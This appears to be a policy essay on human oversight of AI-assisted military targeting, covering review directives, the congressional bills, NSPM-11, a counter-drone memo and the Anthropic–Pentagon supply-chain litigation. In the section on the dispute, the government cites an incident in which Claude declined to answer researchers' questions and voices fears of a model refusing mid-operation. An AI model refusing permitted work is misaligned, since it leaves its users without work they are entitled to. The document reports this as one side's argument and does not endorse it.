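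Software also changes after the review. The directive calls for a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets become substantially different from those that officials approved, but it does not cover decision-support systems. According to an article in The Cove, legal scholars including Klaudia Klonowska and Damian Copeland are debating whether a decision-support system needs a new legal review when its supplier updates, retrains or replaces the model. The article says Australia should define when a new review is required. That would be at least as useful as another review before purchase, because an update can introduce mistakes that reviewers have never seen.

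### The Senate bill and the test office

The Senate's draft defence bill, which expires in early January unless Congress agrees on a text, would make the senior reviews a legal requirement. Liang writes that, besides having a manual fail-safe and letting the operator intervene, systems would have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to assess how using AI affects essential military skills.

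Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the draft's ban on lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The record-keeping clause would be easier to enforce than this ban, because an inspector can check whether a log exists. But records of target selection only show why the machine chose a target, so an army could keep them perfectly and still not know what the officer did with the result.

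The draft would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If near misses included wrong nominations that reviewers stopped, the armed forces would have a collection of their software's real mistakes, which they could use to train reviewers and plant in tests. The directive's definition of "failure" includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, so a reviewer's approval of a wrong target would also belong in the repository. People would still have to report their own mistakes, and few will do so if each entry leads to a reprimand.

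The House text is less detailed but covers decision-support software more explicitly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the bill text would require guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about force, including target development.

The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that these systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The directive already requires the office to set standards for such tests and for the data that programmes collect once a weapon is in use. Yet Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Congress may refuse the cut, and the armed services also run their own tests.

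In its June memorandum, NSPM-11, the White House gave the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The White House was to review the methods before any publication. Under the memorandum, AI should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. These are properties of the machine, so an agency could meet all four requirements without testing the human reviewers.

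### Recording refusals as risks

A Pentagon policy on small drones gives officials a reason to approve requests quickly. Unauthorised drones have flown over American bases, and slow paperwork has been part of the problem. DefenseScoop, a military technology news site, quotes an inspector general's report that found a large percentage of installations lacked approval to use counter-drone equipment.

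Hegseth responded with a memo dated 28 September that identifies safety reviews as one cause of delay and requires the officials who approve requests to treat delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected copy dated 5 November instructs senior officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force in charge of countering drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

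Under the memo, refusing a device, even an unsafe one, leads to a report to a higher office, but the published accounts mention no matching duty to record the risk of approving one. Recording why officials refuse is sensible, and a base commander waiting for permission to jam a drone has good reason to welcome the memo. It does not govern attacks on people abroad.

In a targeting cell, the same arrangement would add to the pressures that already make reviewers approve doubtful targets. A balanced form would have two boxes, one for what might happen if the attack does not go ahead and one for what might happen if the target is wrong. It would take a little longer to fill in, but the captain would have to explain her decision whether she approves or refuses.

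### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can try to limit how armed forces use AI through its contract. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, did this with the Pentagon, which had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, against use in fully autonomous weapons and against mass surveillance of Americans.

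Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, points out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement, but the response was harsher. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. They ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

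The government argues that commanders need tools that will not fail them during an operation. It cited an incident at one agency in which Claude would not answer researchers' questions, and a statement by Anthropic that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the department feared loss of life if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. There is also a democratic argument that voters can remove a president who wages war badly but have no say over a company's terms of use.

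Anthropic argues that the supply chain laws are meant for malicious suppliers, and that the government punished it for speaking publicly and denied it due process. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that one formal determination, dated 3 March, did not reach it until 19 March. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, so the restrictions might also have had little effect on the military. The Pentagon could reply that it should not need a company's permission to change those intentions.

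The government and Anthropic have each won once, because the government used two laws and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In August the California court struck down the designation under one law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a system. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court called the government's record "slim" and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The court's permanent injunction against that designation remains in place.

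On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, so the majority held that the government did not have to prove hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought it did. The majority also found that the dispute arose from a contract term and was unconnected to Anthropic's public advocacy. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the department skipped steps the law requires before an exclusion, and that the court treated the omission as a harmless error.

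Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By early December the court had not announced a decision, so the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts.

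Even if Anthropic wins, contracts look like a weak way to enforce human judgement. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover a decision-support system whose reviewers approve everything, because a person still approves each attack. A supplier may also be unable to see what happens on a classified network. When Anthropic objected to an operation, the government used the objection as part of its case for excluding the company, which is unlikely to encourage other companies to object.

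NSPM-11 makes such clauses harder to obtain. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which personnel depend, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets the order as requiring agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The remaining limit is whatever "any lawful use" excludes, which is uncertain because lawyers disagree about whether the law requires a person to judge each attack, and because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive.

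### Who can impose a sanction

Commanders can punish a reviewer more easily than anyone else can, but they also set the pace at which she works, and they are unlikely to discipline themselves for sending her too many target nominations. Senior officials can refuse to field a weapon, but they answer to the secretary who wants it fielded quickly.

Inspectors general are more independent and can read logs that outsiders cannot. They can publish findings but cannot court-martial anyone, and they decide what to investigate. In April 2026, for example, the Pentagon's inspector general announced an evaluation of whether the armed services had followed the guidance on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems. The Department of War's *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) records that in June the office changed the evaluation's subject to whether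 the systems work together. That is also worth evaluating, but it does not show whether the services followed the guidance.

Courts have been reluctant to intervene during a war. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation of Anthropic. It weighed the company's financial loss against the prospect of judges managing how the Department of War obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Nobody could sue over a breach of NSPM-11 itself, because the memorandum states that it creates no enforceable rights.

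Congress has the strongest sanction because it can withhold money until the Pentagon supplies test results. But Congress must be willing to use that power, and the department can sometimes proceed without new legislation. According to an internal memo on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Members of Congress also need information to know what to punish, and their questions about AI and the Minab school have gone unanswered in public.

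An army has good reasons to hide its sources, current targets and software weaknesses, but some outside checks are still possible. Auditors with security clearances, such as those of the Government Accountability Office, could read the logs and choose the planted nominations, then publish only the overall results. The public would have to trust the auditors, but the auditors would not answer to the commanders whose cells they were testing.

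Some figures would be useful even without an auditor. Central Command already publishes the number of targets it strikes, an average of about 340 a day in the Iran campaign. If it also published how many hours its reviewers had worked, anyone could calculate the average review time per target. An average of one minute would make it very hard to believe that the reviewers had checked most of the targets at all, though an average of 30 minutes would not prove that they had used the time well.
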